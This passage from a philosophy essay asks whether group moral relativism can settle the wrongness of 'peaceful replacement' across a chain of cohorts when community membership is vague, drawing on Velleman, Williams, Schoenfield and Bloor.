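The remaining option is to accept the indeterminacy. Relativists have never claimed that communities have sharp boundaries. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman says that communities have "vague and porous boundaries" and that he treats them as clearly separate only to make theorising easier. If people made their moralities to live with each other, it would be surprising if those moralities already settled whether they applied to successors nobody had met.

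High stakes don't create an answer either. Suppose a man leaves his fortune to "my nearest neighbour", and two families live exactly the same distance away. The money matters enormously to both, but no research will show which he meant. A theory that gave a definite answer here would be a worse theory, and the same may be true of a moral theory that gave a precise verdict on cohort 50.

Bernard Williams's "relativism of distance" offers another reason to be content without a verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that we can properly call an outlook just or unjust only if it is a real option for us, one we could adopt without losing our grip on reality. A medieval samurai's outlook is not a real option for us, and cohort 90's may be just as remote, so perhaps we shouldn't expect to pass judgment on it. But each cohort's outlook is a real option for its neighbours,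 and there is no obvious point at which outlooks stop being real options for us. It is therefore vague which outlooks are too distant for us to judge. Williams's view also doesn't help cohort 50 decide what to do about cohort 51.

The more serious difficulty is that people don't usually treat moral questions like other borderline cases. Schoenfield mentions Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose breeder couldn't decide whether it was red or orange. Nobody worries about this, because anyone who has looked at the apple knows everything about it except what to call it. If peaceful replacement were like that, people who knew all the opinions in the chain should be able to dismiss the question of whether it was wrong, but most would probably keep worrying about it.

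A relativist can say that people who worried about succession would be worrying about something other than membership, such as whether their great-grandchildren will love anybody or whether anyone will still sing. Those questions may well have answers. This reply is plausible, but it means that people would have to decide about succession by what they care about, because their group's standards would not settle the question. Objectivists will say that this is when people most need a moral truth to guide them.

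Vague membership counts against the positive half of group relativism, the claim that a community's standards can serve in place of absolute ones. They can still do so for murder, which is wrong by the standards of every admissible version of "us". For peaceful replacement, they can do so only if the admissible versions agree, and a relativist has no guarantee that they will. The objection doesn't show that objectivism is true, because vague communities are no evidence that one morality is valid for everyone. It therefore leaves standing relativism as the sociologist David Bloor defines it, in a passage Sodoma quotes, as simply the negation of absolutism.
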